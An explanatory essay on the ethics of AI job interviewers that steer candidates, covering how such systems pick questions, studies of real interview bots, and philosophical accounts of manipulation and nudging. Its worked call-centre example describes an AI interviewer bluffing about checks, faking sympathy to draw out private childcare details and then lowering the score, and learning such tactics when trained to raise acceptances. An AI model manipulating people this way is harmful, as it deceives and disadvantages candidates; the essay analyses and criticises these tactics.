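# The ethics of AI interviewers that influence job candidates: persuasion, nudging and consent

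## How AI interviewers work and where they can influence a candidate

An AI interviewer is a computer system that asks a person questions and records the answers. It may also score them. Employers use AI interviewers mainly near the start of hiring, to decide which applicants a human recruiter will meet. The questions may come as text in a chat window, by voice on the phone, or in a video call. The person answering, called the candidate, may be seeking a new job or a promotion, or may be under review in their current job.

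Every interviewer affects the answers they get. A recruiter who nods at one story and frowns at the next will probably hear more stories like the first, and most people regard that as ordinary conversation. An AI interviewer also affects answers, but an employer can use the same one on thousands of people and can set in its instructions how it words questions, what it praises and which facts about the job it mentions. Someone therefore has to decide whether it should steer candidates at all, and what the employer would owe them if it did.

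Independent figures on adoption tend to cover all AI in recruitment, not just interviews. In a December 2025 survey for *The State of AI in HR 2026* by SHRM, the American membership body for human resources, 27% of HR staff reported that their organisations used AI in recruiting. That includes routine uses such as reading résumés and scheduling, so the share running AI interviews is presumably much smaller. The CIPD, SHRM's British counterpart, puts AI use in recruitment at 44% of organisations, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026). SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* reported in July 2026 that AI interviews have spread fastest where there are many applicants and few recruiters, as in frontline and campus hiring.

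### Recorded and live interviews

In a recorded or "asynchronous" interview, the candidate answers questions on an online platform with no interviewer there to respond. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, note that employers now widely use AI to assess these recordings. An AI that only scores the recordings cannot react to what candidates say, but it can still influence them, because people who know or suspect that a machine will judge them may answer differently.

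A live AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions. According to *Modular AI-Powered Interviewer with Dynamic Question Generation and Expertise Profiling* (2026), early products such as HireVue and Tengai relied mostly on older language software, which limited their follow-ups. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, removed much of that limit, and designers now choose how much freedom to give the interviewer. The research system in *Can AI interview?* (2026) may only write follow-ups to main questions that a researcher has set in advance, while some earlier research systems invented new questions under broad headings. The narrower design keeps the interview tied to questions that a person can justify.

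An auditor checking for unfair influence can read the whole script of a recorded interview before any candidate takes it. This isn't possible with a live AI interviewer, which writes part of its script during the conversation and does so differently for each candidate.

### What the interview is for

A job interview has two purposes that are in tension. The employer wants to find out how well the candidate would do the work, and also wants a good candidate to accept the job.

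For the first purpose, personnel psychologists generally recommend a structured interview, in which the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions, usually in the same order, and scores the answers on a scale set in advance. The aim is validity, meaning the interview measures what the employer thinks it measures. One common check is to correlate interview scores with the later job performance of the people hired. Structured interviews have tended to do better on this check than free conversation, partly because candidates' scores depend less on which questions they happened to get.

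Adaptive follow-ups reduce that advantage, since two people applying for the same post may answer quite different questions. They can also help a capable person whose first answer was vague. Separating the effect of adapting questions from the effect of asking more of them takes some care. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a psychological study outside hiring, gave one group both adaptive follow-ups and four fixed ones that were the same for everyone. The adaptive exchanges were longer, with a median of 532 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 368. But those counts include the questions, which quoted the participant's words, so they don't show that people had more to say.

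An interviewer's influence can make an assessment more or less valid. Reassurance may let a nervous candidate show what they know, but a question that gives away the desired answer makes the reply nearly useless. Flattery is a further risk when the interviewer is also used for recruiting, because it may help sell the job to the person being assessed.

### From the greeting to the first questions

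When a candidate for a warehouse supervisor's job joins a live voice interview, the system first explains what will happen. It may also say that it is an AI, which some laws now require. Connecticut's has done so since October 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). This introduction can already influence the candidate. Someone who hears "a relaxed chat" may be less guarded than someone who hears "an assessment", although the scoring is the same. A warning that the system checks for dishonest answers could discourage candidates from making things up, or make an honest person sound stiff.

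In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had their voice system, InterviewBot, interview 15 university students about their use of AI tools, then classified all 428 of its turns. The human researcher who introduced each session told the students that there were no right answers. Five of the 15 later reported that they had relaxed or opened up more because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. That comfort is harmless in a research interview, but a job candidate who felt the same would be mistaken, because the purpose of a job interview is to judge them.

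The AI interviewer's voice and appearance are also part of the framing. Candidates may say more to a warm voice than they would type in a text box, and a face on the screen might strengthen or undermine that effect. The co-founder of Tenzo AI, a recruiting-software company, told SHRM that candidates' satisfaction fell when the company tried animated avatars. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and satisfaction is a poor guide to how a face affects candidates' answers.

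The fixed questions come next, and both their order and their wording can influence the answers. A candidate who has just described their worst failure at work may rate their own leadership more modestly a minute later. "You're comfortable with night shifts, aren't you?" invites a yes more than "How do you feel about night shifts?" does. An interviewer can also ask too many questions at once. InterviewBot was instructed to ask one at a time, but 28.7% of its turns that included a question included several, and students often answered only the first. In a scored interview, a candidate could lose marks for leaving the others unanswered.

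### How the system picks a follow-up

AI interviewers use different rules to decide when to ask a follow-up question. *PolyInterview* (2026), a platform for practising job interviews, checks each answer for contradiction, clarity and interest, then asks up to one, two or three further questions, depending on how demanding an interviewer the user has selected. The interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* follows up on unclear, inconsistent or emotionally charged material. These rules are reasonable ways to learn more, but they also put pressure on the candidate about particular topics. For example, a candidate who is asked a third question about the same career gap can infer that the gap is a problem.

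In *Beyond the Resumé*, Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) give the clearest public account of such a mechanism for hiring. They released an open-source text interviewer that starts from a rubric, a table of the qualities the employer cares about. Each quality, such as autonomy, has levels (low, medium and high in their tests), with a short description of what a person at each level knows or does. One of the interviewer's two LLM components, which they call the judge, keeps a running estimate of the candidate while the other writes the questions.

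The judge's estimate, or "belief", is a set of probabilities p(z | x, R) for each quality, where z is the candidate's true level, x is the evidence so far (the résumé and every turn of the interview) and R is the rubric. After each answer, the judge revises the probabilities and records its reasons. In one logged case, a résumé claimed that a fraud-detection model had gone into use, but the candidate explained that a compliance reorganisation had prevented it. The judge withdrew the claim as evidence and moved a little probability from high to medium, but did not treat the cancelled launch as a sign of low ability.

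Stuart and colleagues measure how much an answer changed the judge's estimates by adding the absolute changes in probability at each level and halving the total. If the probabilities for autonomy go from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the changes are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the distance is 0.2. They then average this distance over all the qualities. When new answers produce only a small average distance, the interview has yielded most of the information it will.

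The question-writer has instructions to draw out information that fills in the rubric. Suppose the warehouse candidate says "we sorted out the backlog". If the rubric separates people who rely on others from people who act alone, the natural next question is "what did you do yourself?" For now, the LLM picks questions by reading the rubric and the conversation, and the system uses the judge's running probabilities only for scoring. Stuart and colleagues also tried showing the probabilities to the question-writer, which would let it probe wherever the judge was least sure. In a trial with 30 simulated applicants, question-writers that could see the rubric clearly did better than those that could not, but adding the probabilities made little difference. They therefore ran their main test without showing the question-writer the probabilities, and they leave a formal method for picking the most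 informative question to future work.

The main test used 180 simulated applicants, each played by an LLM with a résumé and a hidden ability profile, over 12 rounds of questions. The average movement fell from 0.062 after the first answer to 0.021 after the last. At the end, the system matched 76.1% of applicants to the correct one of six profiles. With the résumé alone it matched 16.7%, the same as guessing, because the researchers had paired every résumé with all six profiles. The questions therefore did extract information, but the test doesn't establish how much they would extract from real people. Stuart and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation probably misses applicants who overstate their abilities or ask for clarification.

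The researchers chose among question-writers by how much each one moved the judge's probabilities, but a leading question can also move them. If the wording tempts a candidate into a boast or an unfair admission, the probabilities will change just as they would after an honest answer. A developer who used this measure to improve a system for real candidates would need another way to check that the answers were still the candidates' own.

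InterviewBot had nearly the opposite problem. It asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of its turns, and gave bare acknowledgments in 27.1%. Many of its remarks expressed approval. Zhang and colleagues distinguish praise for a contribution ("Those are great examples") from endorsement of a view the speaker has not settled on. When a student described how firms might use AI to train staff, the bot added that it "could definitely speed up learning processes", and only then asked about downsides. The student still listed several, so the exchange shows where influence could occur more than it shows an effect. The study also covered just one mid-2025 voice model and 15 people. Such a remark may well influence job candidates more, because they are looking for hints about what the employer wants to hear.

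### From the candidate's questions to the decision

Candidates can usually ask about the job towards the end of the interview, and some AI interviewers can answer. The recruitment firm Joveo told SHRM that its interviewer can explain the company or the position, rephrase confusing questions and adjust its style to put people at ease. Its answers about the job could influence the candidate's own decision about whether to take it. Even if everything it said were true, the system could sway that decision by mentioning the pay and promotion prospects but leaving out the compulsory overtime.

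Even a brief closing can matter. A candidate told "You did really well" might stop applying elsewhere. An AI interviewer may also end the interview too soon. InterviewBot cut off one session while the student was still engaged, and its design gave the researchers no way to step in once an interview had begun.

After the interview, the software produces a transcript and often a score or a written summary for the hiring team. In the system from Stuart and colleagues, real applicants would never see the judge's probabilities, while the employer would get the transcript and the full log. A transcript preserves the question next to the answer, but a summary may keep "the candidate is reluctant to work nights" and omit the question that prompted it. SHRM warns that managers may treat such summaries as decisions.

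Hiring systems differ in who makes the final decision. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, distinguish systems that observe, recommend, prepare an action or carry it out. None of the 40 works they coded established that an AI could safely make the final employment decision. Most designers therefore keep a person in charge, but that person may meet only the candidates the AI lets through. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange with about 1.5 million applications a year, uses an AI interviewer called Milo for roles below director level and has made more than 240 hires after that first screening, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Is Taking Over This Crucial Part of the Recruiting Process*.

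### Influence, steering and the candidate's position

Influence here means any effect the interview has on what the candidate thinks, feels, says or does, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering is influence that someone designed, instructed or trained the system to have. InterviewBot's endorsement of workplace AI was influence, though its instructions didn't include making one. The same sentence from a system instructed to make candidates enthusiastic about AI would be steering. The distinction is less clear when a developer has trained a model to be agreeable in general and the model is then agreeable in an interview.

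An AI interviewer could steer a candidate toward the warehouse's night shifts in several ways. Persuasion offers reasons the candidate can weigh, such as higher pay, and might include showing them the rota. A nudge changes how the choice is presented without removing options or changing incentives much, for instance by listing the night shift first. Coercion uses threats, such as a warning that candidates who refuse will go on a blacklist shared with other employers. Manipulation is meant to cover wrongful steering that is neither coercion nor honest reasoning, but philosophers disagree about how to define it.

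Even mild steering deserves attention because of the candidate's position. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a student who disliked the bot stood to lose a $10 gift card at most. A job candidate may need the wages, and usually cannot see which answers raised or lowered the score, so they have little way to notice that a question has misled them. Refusing the interview often means giving up the application. The Global Recruiter reports that when the career-services firm Careerminds UK asked 1,000 British full-time workers about a first interview run by AI, 11.2% expected to withdraw and another 33.4% would go ahead but feel uncomfortable.

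## When influence becomes manipulation

People use the word "manipulation", usually as a criticism, for many kinds of influence, including guilt trips, flattery, nagging and peer pressure. It is hard to say what these have in common. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. The answer to the first question limits the answer to the second. For example, if manipulation includes every influence except coercion and rational persuasion, then treating all manipulation as wrong would condemn a good deal of ordinary social life.

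### One hesitation, six responses

Suppose an AI interviewer asks an applicant for a call-centre job whether they could work night shifts, and the applicant hesitates. The system could respond in any of these ways:

1. It states the facts. Nights run from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and pay 15% more.
2. It arranges the facts, putting the pay supplement first and the drawbacks, such as the lack of buses at 6 a.m., last.
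3. It warns the applicant, truthfully, that the company checks answers.
4. It bluffs, giving the same warning when nobody checks anything.
5. It cites the majority: "Most of the people we hired said yes." This is true.
6. It simulates sympathy: "That sounds difficult. Is something going on at home?" The applicant explains that nobody else can look after their son at night, and the system lowers their score for availability.

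All six are steering if the employer set the system up to use them. The facts, their arrangement and the majority figure encourage the applicant to say yes. The two warnings encourage honesty, and the sympathy draws out something the applicant might have preferred to keep private. Whether any of them serves the purpose of an interview is a separate question.

### Going around a person's reasoning

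Rational persuasion works through a person's reasoning, so manipulation might seem to work by bypassing it. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it were as powerful as people imagine, because a hidden message to drink Coke would make someone go to the fridge without thinking.

Taken literally, this definition covers almost nothing. A guilt trip doesn't stop anyone from reasoning, and the call-centre applicant keeps thinking about night shifts whichever response they hear. Defenders can loosen the definition so that manipulation means bringing non-rational influences into someone's thinking. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly wrote that manipulation doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

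The loosened version counts too many kinds of influence as manipulation. One counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is dressing up for an interview. This is an attempt at non-rational influence, because what someone wears on one day is poor evidence of what they are usually like, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. Graphic pictures of what happens to people who text while driving raise the same problem.

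Massimo Renzo proposes a more careful version, in which manipulators use a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They deliberately interfere with the person's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, so that the person fails to respond to them properly. This fits the bluff well, because the applicant reasons sensibly from a false premise. But it leaves open which reasons matter. The applicant has reasons to want the money and to be at home at night, and presumably a moral reason to answer truthfully. A single remark from the interviewer could help the applicant respond to one of these reasons while making it harder to respond to another.

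### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence or, more fully, as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision.

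Their best argument contrasts manipulation with persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. An employee usually knows when a manager is giving an argument or making a threat. People live with many influences and don't feel manipulated, because they can notice most of them and make allowances. They can't make allowances for an influence they don't know about, which would explain why people who discover manipulation afterwards feel tricked.

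On this account, the bluff is manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way of influencing someone covertly. The simulated sympathy is manipulation too if the applicant doesn't realise that it is a technique for getting information. The majority figure is a less obvious case. Susser and colleagues count telling people what others have decided as a covert method, because it triggers a tendency to conform. The applicant hears the figure but may not notice how strongly it influences them.

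Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can also be completely open. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. In another case, from Moti Gorin, one of two colleagues competing for a promotion tempts the other, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again, and makes no secret of why. An AI interviewer could apply a milder form of open pressure by asking an applicant about working nights for the fourth time and adding that colleagues will have to cover the shifts. The applicant might give in while understanding exactly what was happening.

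Susser and colleagues suspect that cases like these are failed attempts at hidden influence. They argue that once someone knows about an influence, that knowledge becomes part of how the person decides. Klenk has a further objection that doesn't rely on intuitions about examples. Suppose two applicants hear the same fake sympathy and only one sees through it. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, the employer manipulated only the other applicant, although it did the same thing to both. Klenk thinks the manipulator's conduct should determine whether manipulation occurred. He adds that the hidden-influence view makes detecting the trick seem like the victim's responsibility, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators.

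Klenk seems to be right that manipulation need not be hidden. A defender of the opposing view could reply that the manipulator only has to try to hide the influence, and Susser and colleagues do at one point call attempted covertness central. That reply accounts for the two applicants but not for the father, who wasn't trying to hide anything. The disagreement matters in practice because if manipulation had to be hidden, an employer could stop manipulating applicants just by announcing the technique, whether or not they had agreed to it.

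### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Noggle compared these to levers that the manipulator moves away from what the manipulator takes to be their proper settings. This view, usually called the trickery account, has the advantage of explaining many kinds of manipulation. A bluff produces a false belief, and fake sympathy produces trust that the situation doesn't warrant. The account also allows for honest appeals to emotion, such as making someone feel guilty about something they ought to feel guilty about.

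Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives several counterexamples. A husband who cooks badly tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the meal. This is surely manipulative, but he needn't be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. A politician who doesn't care at all about the environment gives voters excellent arguments for protecting it because she has noticed that they care. A school cafeteria manager who puts the salad where pupils will reach for it wants them to eat better, not to reason badly.

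An account of manipulation must also settle whose norms count. If the influencer's own view decides, an employer who sincerely thinks night work suits everybody could stir up enthusiasm for it without manipulating anyone. Werner (2024) objects that an account centred on the influencer can't simply ignore whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid. But under an objective standard, an interviewer who passed on an honest mistake might count as a manipulator.

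The husband's threat suggests that manipulation is a kind of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King developed this idea in a 1986 book on informed consent. Their example is a patient who isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. On this view, manipulation lies between persuasion, which puts no pressure on people, and coercion, which puts overwhelming pressure on them. The idea suits hiring in one respect, because people who badly need money are especially vulnerable to pressure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

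If the applicant believes both warnings, the true one and the bluff apply the same pressure, so pressure can't be what makes the bluff worse. Misdirection often involves no pressure. Most writers in this tradition say only that pressure is one way of manipulating people.

The line between manipulation and coercion is also unclear. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines coercion narrowly, as force or the threat of it, but in *Manipulation* he also allows that an employer who threatens to fire someone for not working Saturdays has in an important respect coerced them. A call centre that truthfully tells an applicant the job requires night work is harder to classify. An applicant who refuses loses nothing they already had, but they may have no other way to pay the rent.

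Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases but doesn't explain why one word should cover both. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, suggests that the common element is a mistake, an idea he returned to in March 2026 in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*. Trickery leads someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure leads them to act against their own better judgment. For example, an applicant might think working nights is a bad idea but say yes to end an awkward moment. This account may not describe many applicants, though, because someone who needs the job and gives in to the pressure could be making the most sensible choice available.

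Other philosophers have given up looking for a strict definition. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, says there is still no broad philosophical theory of manipulation. In his view, manipulation has no sharp boundary. Cases resemble the clearest examples more or less closely, depending on features such as whether the influence exploits a weakness and how far it departs from what people would expect in the situation.

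### Respect for reflection, and indifference to reasons

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to someone's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he defines it as influence that doesn't respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He doesn't claim that either definition covers every case.

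The definition has the advantage of making manipulation a matter of degree, which seems right, and it doesn't require the influence to be hidden. It also fits how people often feel betrayed afterwards because they think they never got a fair chance to decide. The simulated sympathy would count as manipulative under this definition, because the applicant never gets to consider whether to tell a prospective employer about their childcare.

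Much depends on the word "sufficiently", which Sunstein says he left open on purpose. A question about night shifts presumably calls for more reflection than a choice of lunch, but an employer can't tell from the definition how much more. Sunstein raises another difficulty in a footnote. Some reactions, such as liking a food or being attracted to a person, are properly automatic. Using vivid pictures and associations to influence them could be manipulation even though they never called for deliberation. Klenk makes the opposite complaint, that plenty of harmless influences, such as a calm voice that settles a nervous applicant, make no attempt to engage reflection.

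Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method of bringing it about without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing it. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk's test is what the influencer would have done if the method had not revealed reasons. A persuader would have chosen a different method, while a manipulator would have used the same one because it worked.

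Klenk's test then covers the guilt trip, the bluff, the cafeteria and the politician who doesn't care about the environment. But it can also count the first response on the list, which states the hours and the pay, as manipulation. An employer that gives these facts because applicants need to know them is persuading. If it gives them only because trials found that facts raise acceptances, and would have used flattery if that had worked better, it is manipulating applicants under Klenk's test. Many readers will find that hard to accept when the applicant has heard only relevant facts.

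Klenk can reply that manipulation, as he defines it, isn't always wrong. Parents often manipulate small children, usually with good reason. This reply makes the result easier to accept, but it also makes the label less useful, since someone auditing an AI interviewer would still have to work out whether the manipulation was objectionable.

### Where the accounts agree and split

None of these writers discusses the call centre, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions. In the table, "bypassing reason" has its looser meaning, and "trickery" refers to Noggle's 1996 version.

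| Response | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Failure to respect reflection | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the facts | No | No | No | No | No | Depends on why |
| Puts the supplement first | Yes | Probably | Depends on the aim | No | Borderline | Depends on why |
| Warns truthfully | No | No | No | Possibly | No | Depends on why |
| Bluffs about checks | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Possibly | A lie, which Sunstein treats separately | Yes |
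| Cites the majority | Depends on how it works | Probably | Depends on the aim | Probably | Borderline | Depends on why |
| Simulates sympathy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The simulated sympathy is the hardest to defend. It counts as manipulation on every account except the pressure account, and hardly anyone thinks pressure is the only form of manipulation. The bluff is nearly as hard to defend. Sunstein's separate category for lies doesn't excuse the employer, because he objects to lies on much the same grounds as manipulation. The truthful warning is mostly acceptable, regardless of what experiments may find about its effect on what candidates say.

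The accounts disagree about the majority figure partly because it can influence applicants in more than one way. An applicant who hears that most people hired said yes will probably conclude that saying yes helps. But if 90% of those hired and 90% of those rejected said yes, the answer made no visible difference. Sunstein describes a similar trick, in which a seller truthfully mentions "dozens of satisfied customers" of a pain remedy that nobody has shown to work. He calls that deception without a lie. The employer could fix this part of the problem by giving both percentages.

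Fixing it might not be enough. Noggle (2021) argues in *Manipulation in Politics* that appeals to what other people do can be manipulative without deceiving anyone, because they exploit the tendency to follow a crowd. An applicant could know both percentages and still feel strange about being the one to say no.

It may be possible to judge particular cases without choosing a definition of manipulation. According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Barnhill suggests finding out what worries people when they call something manipulative, and then asking whether that feature is really a problem. For the fake sympathy, the worry is that applicants think they are confiding in someone when they are supplying evidence, and an employer can act on that without settling the definition.

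### Nudges

Putting the pay supplement first is a nudge. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term for gentle influences that help people choose better, such as making saving for retirement the default. An employer with a rota to fill may have priorities other than helping candidates choose well, so the defence that nudges are good for people doesn't necessarily apply.

Another common defence is that some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the first version. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to put one first. Similarly, the interviewer has to mention the money either before or after the buses. People who make this defence conclude that deliberately choosing one framing can't be manipulation, because there is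 no neutral way to speak.

The fact that people can't escape accidental influence doesn't excuse influencing them on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a story about Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones couldn't have avoided bumping into people, but that doesn't justify what he did to his rival.

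This defeats the argument from unavoidability, but it doesn't prove that the nudge is wrong. Shoving someone off a train is wrong however crowded the train is, and a critic still has to explain how mentioning the money first resembles a shove. The cases also differ because Jones could have kept still, while the interviewer has to present the details in some order. The employer can control its reason for choosing that order. It could give the hours first, since everything else depends on them, or vary the order at random between applicants. The order would still influence each applicant, but it wouldn't have been chosen to make them say yes.

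Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge is hidden, and whether it exploits a weakness in people's decision-making or helps to correct one. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, since these encourage people to slow down and think. They consider placing healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified. By this standard, an AI interviewer could acceptably display the pay and the drawbacks side by side and let the applicant read them before answering. It would not be acceptable for it to read out the pay supplement in a warm voice and hurry through the rest.

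Sunstein generally considers informing people harmless, but he makes an exception for disclosures that fix attention on one of many aspects of a situation. An interviewer that gave the hours and the supplement but never mentioned the buses could fall under this exception. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms turn a nudge into manipulation, so an employer can't settle the question by consulting an accepted list.

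The problem may also lie in the interview's structure rather than its wording. Suppose an applicant who agrees to work nights moves straight to the next topic, while one who declines gets five more questions about availability. An auditor who checked those questions one by one might find nothing wrong with them. Sunstein uses the term "sludge" for deliberate friction like this, which discourages people from choosing something. Noggle distinguishes influencing someone's state of mind from rearranging their situation so that they do what the manipulator wants, and people call both manipulation.

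### When nobody intends it

Suppose instead that nobody wrote the six responses, and the employer trained its interviewer to raise the share of job offers that applicants accept. The system tried many ways of talking about night shifts and kept those that led to acceptances. It could well end up citing the majority or faking sympathy without anyone planning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps whichever ones increase purchases or votes for a candidate.

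Some definitions make it hard to call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues require an intention to influence someone covertly, and Noggle's 1996 account requires an attempt to make the person fall short of a norm. The employer wanted acceptances and may never have thought about how the system would get them. Whether the system itself intends anything is at best unclear. Graff (2025) concludes in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that manipulation is the wrong way to analyse many cases of algorithms selecting what people see online, because the standard accounts presuppose an intention or attitude that nobody can find in those cases. He proposes basing the objection on a right to one's own reasons instead.

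Others have tried to keep the word "manipulation" but adjust its meaning. In a chapter summarised by Jongepier and Klenk, Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that people might speak as if machines could manipulate them, even if machines can't literally do so. In another chapter, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that the manipulation resulting from systems that maximise users' engagement is more like collective action, and that nobody can trace it to any one person's intentions.

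Human manipulators may also intend less than the stricter definitions suppose. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who showers extravagant gifts on relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Joan's behavior seems manipulative even though she never consciously intended that effect. Philosophers who disagree because they require conscious intent would have to say something similar about young children, who seem able to manipulate their parents without any elaborate plan.

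On Klenk's account, influence can be manipulative merely because the influencer is indifferent to whether the method reveals reasons. Training an AI interviewer to get offers accepted fits this account almost perfectly. The training keeps any sentence that works, whether it shows the applicant a good reason to take the job or just makes refusing uncomfortable. The system can't be blamed for failing to care, but the employer chose what to reward and could have chosen differently. One view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers is that such an algorithm is manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from treating people this way.

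This seems the most useful approach for an AI interviewer because it gives investigators something to look for. They can ask whether the employer measured anything besides acceptances, such as whether applicants could describe the night shift accurately when they accepted. They can also ask what the employer did when it found that a sentence raised acceptances but lowered applicants' understanding. Intentions are much harder to establish, especially when several companies built the system.

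Manipulation can also be analysed from the applicant's side. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that technology can leave people manipulated whether or not it has intentions. In his view, behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and technology can make injustice possible. Applying this view means deciding what justice requires of a job interview before judging whether an applicant was manipulated.

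### Why manipulation is wrong when it is

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. If an interrogator could find a bomb in time only by manipulating the person who planted it, most people would want the interrogator to go ahead. A common view is that manipulation normally counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. On that view, it is still better to avoid manipulation when something else would work just as well. An employer can usually find out whether a candidate would work night shifts by describing them fully and asking, so it would struggle to claim that it had no alternative.

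The most obvious objection to manipulation is the harm it can cause. An applicant may accept shifts they can't manage and lose the job within weeks, or be turned down because of what they said about their son. But manipulation can be objectionable even when it turns out well. If the supplement-first pitch pushes someone into night shifts that they come to love, Susser and colleagues would say the person has still been harmed, because manipulation damages the process of deciding.

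Sunstein (2025) gives a more practical version of the argument from harm in *Evaluating Manipulation*. He points out that manipulators replace people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who probably know less. In the call centre case, the applicant knows how they sleep, who can look after the child and how they would get home at six in the morning, while an employer with a gap in the rota probably doesn't.

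Many philosophers think the deeper problem is autonomy, a person's ability to make decisions for reasons they recognise and endorse as their own. Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulated people still make choices and that much manipulation is benign. Romance, for instance, would be difficult without it. Defenders of autonomy can answer that false information makes people less able to achieve the goals they have chosen, even if they are free to choose. They can also say that an autonomous person would welcome romantic manipulation, so it doesn't wrong anyone.

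Part of this dispute may be testable. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that researchers should not assume without evidence that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. After an interview, a researcher could tell applicants how the AI interviewer had chosen its words and ask whether they still stood by their answers. Some would probably be indignant, and others might say they would have agreed to work nights anyway.

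A third explanation is that manipulators treat people as things. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason works as well as a good one if it moves the person. Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong because it uses someone's own ability to reason and act for the manipulator's purposes. In the fake sympathy example, the applicant tries to give a considerate, honest explanation, and the system uses that effort to mark them down. This objection needn't rule out warmth, because an interviewer can reassure a nervous person without treating them as a thing, and a theory that permitted only cold argument would be hard to believe.

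Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is wrong in any special way. She argues that when it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. On this view, one could object to the bluff as a lie and to the fake sympathy as an invasion of the applicant's privacy, without settling what manipulation is. Her view is less helpful with the supplement-first pitch, which doesn't obviously infringe any right. Either the pitch isn't wrong, or applicants have a right that nobody has named yet. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship. This may handle the case better, because applicants expect employers to talk up a job a little, but not to use a sympathetic question as a test.

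Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated. He is more cautious about making it a legal right, because the definition could be too vague for people to follow or broad enough to forbid harmless behaviour. He would start by banning the most egregious practices. Some manipulation, he says, amounts to theft, as when companies hide terms or automatically enrol people in programmes that take their money and time. The fake sympathy is similar in that the employer obtains information the applicant might not have given knowingly. A law could define that practice and the bluff about checks fairly precisely, but a law against mentioning the pay first would also cover most job advertisements.

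## Whether an interviewer should steer at all

Steering a candidate can be a mistake even when it isn't manipulative. An employer interviews people to learn about them, and anything that changes their answers may change what the employer learns. This problem arises whatever the purpose of the steering, though how much it matters depends partly on that purpose.

### What steering does to a score

Suppose an AI interviewer scores candidates on how well they plan their work. One can write each score as a sum:

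observed score = true score + steering effect + noise

The true score is the score a perfect interview would give. The steering effect is the amount the interviewer's influence adds to or subtracts from it. Noise is the effect of accidents, such as a bad night's sleep or a question that happened to suit the candidate.

Suppose two candidates, Ana and Ben, have true scores of 6 and 7, and the interview measures them without noise. If a friendly remark adds one point to each score, Ben still leads, 8 to 7. If it adds two points to Ana's score and none to Ben's, Ana leads, 8 to 7, and the employer picks the weaker planner. The order reverses whenever steering favours the weaker candidate by more than the true gap between them. Closely matched candidates are therefore the most likely to swap places, and they are also the ones the employer most needs the interview to separate.

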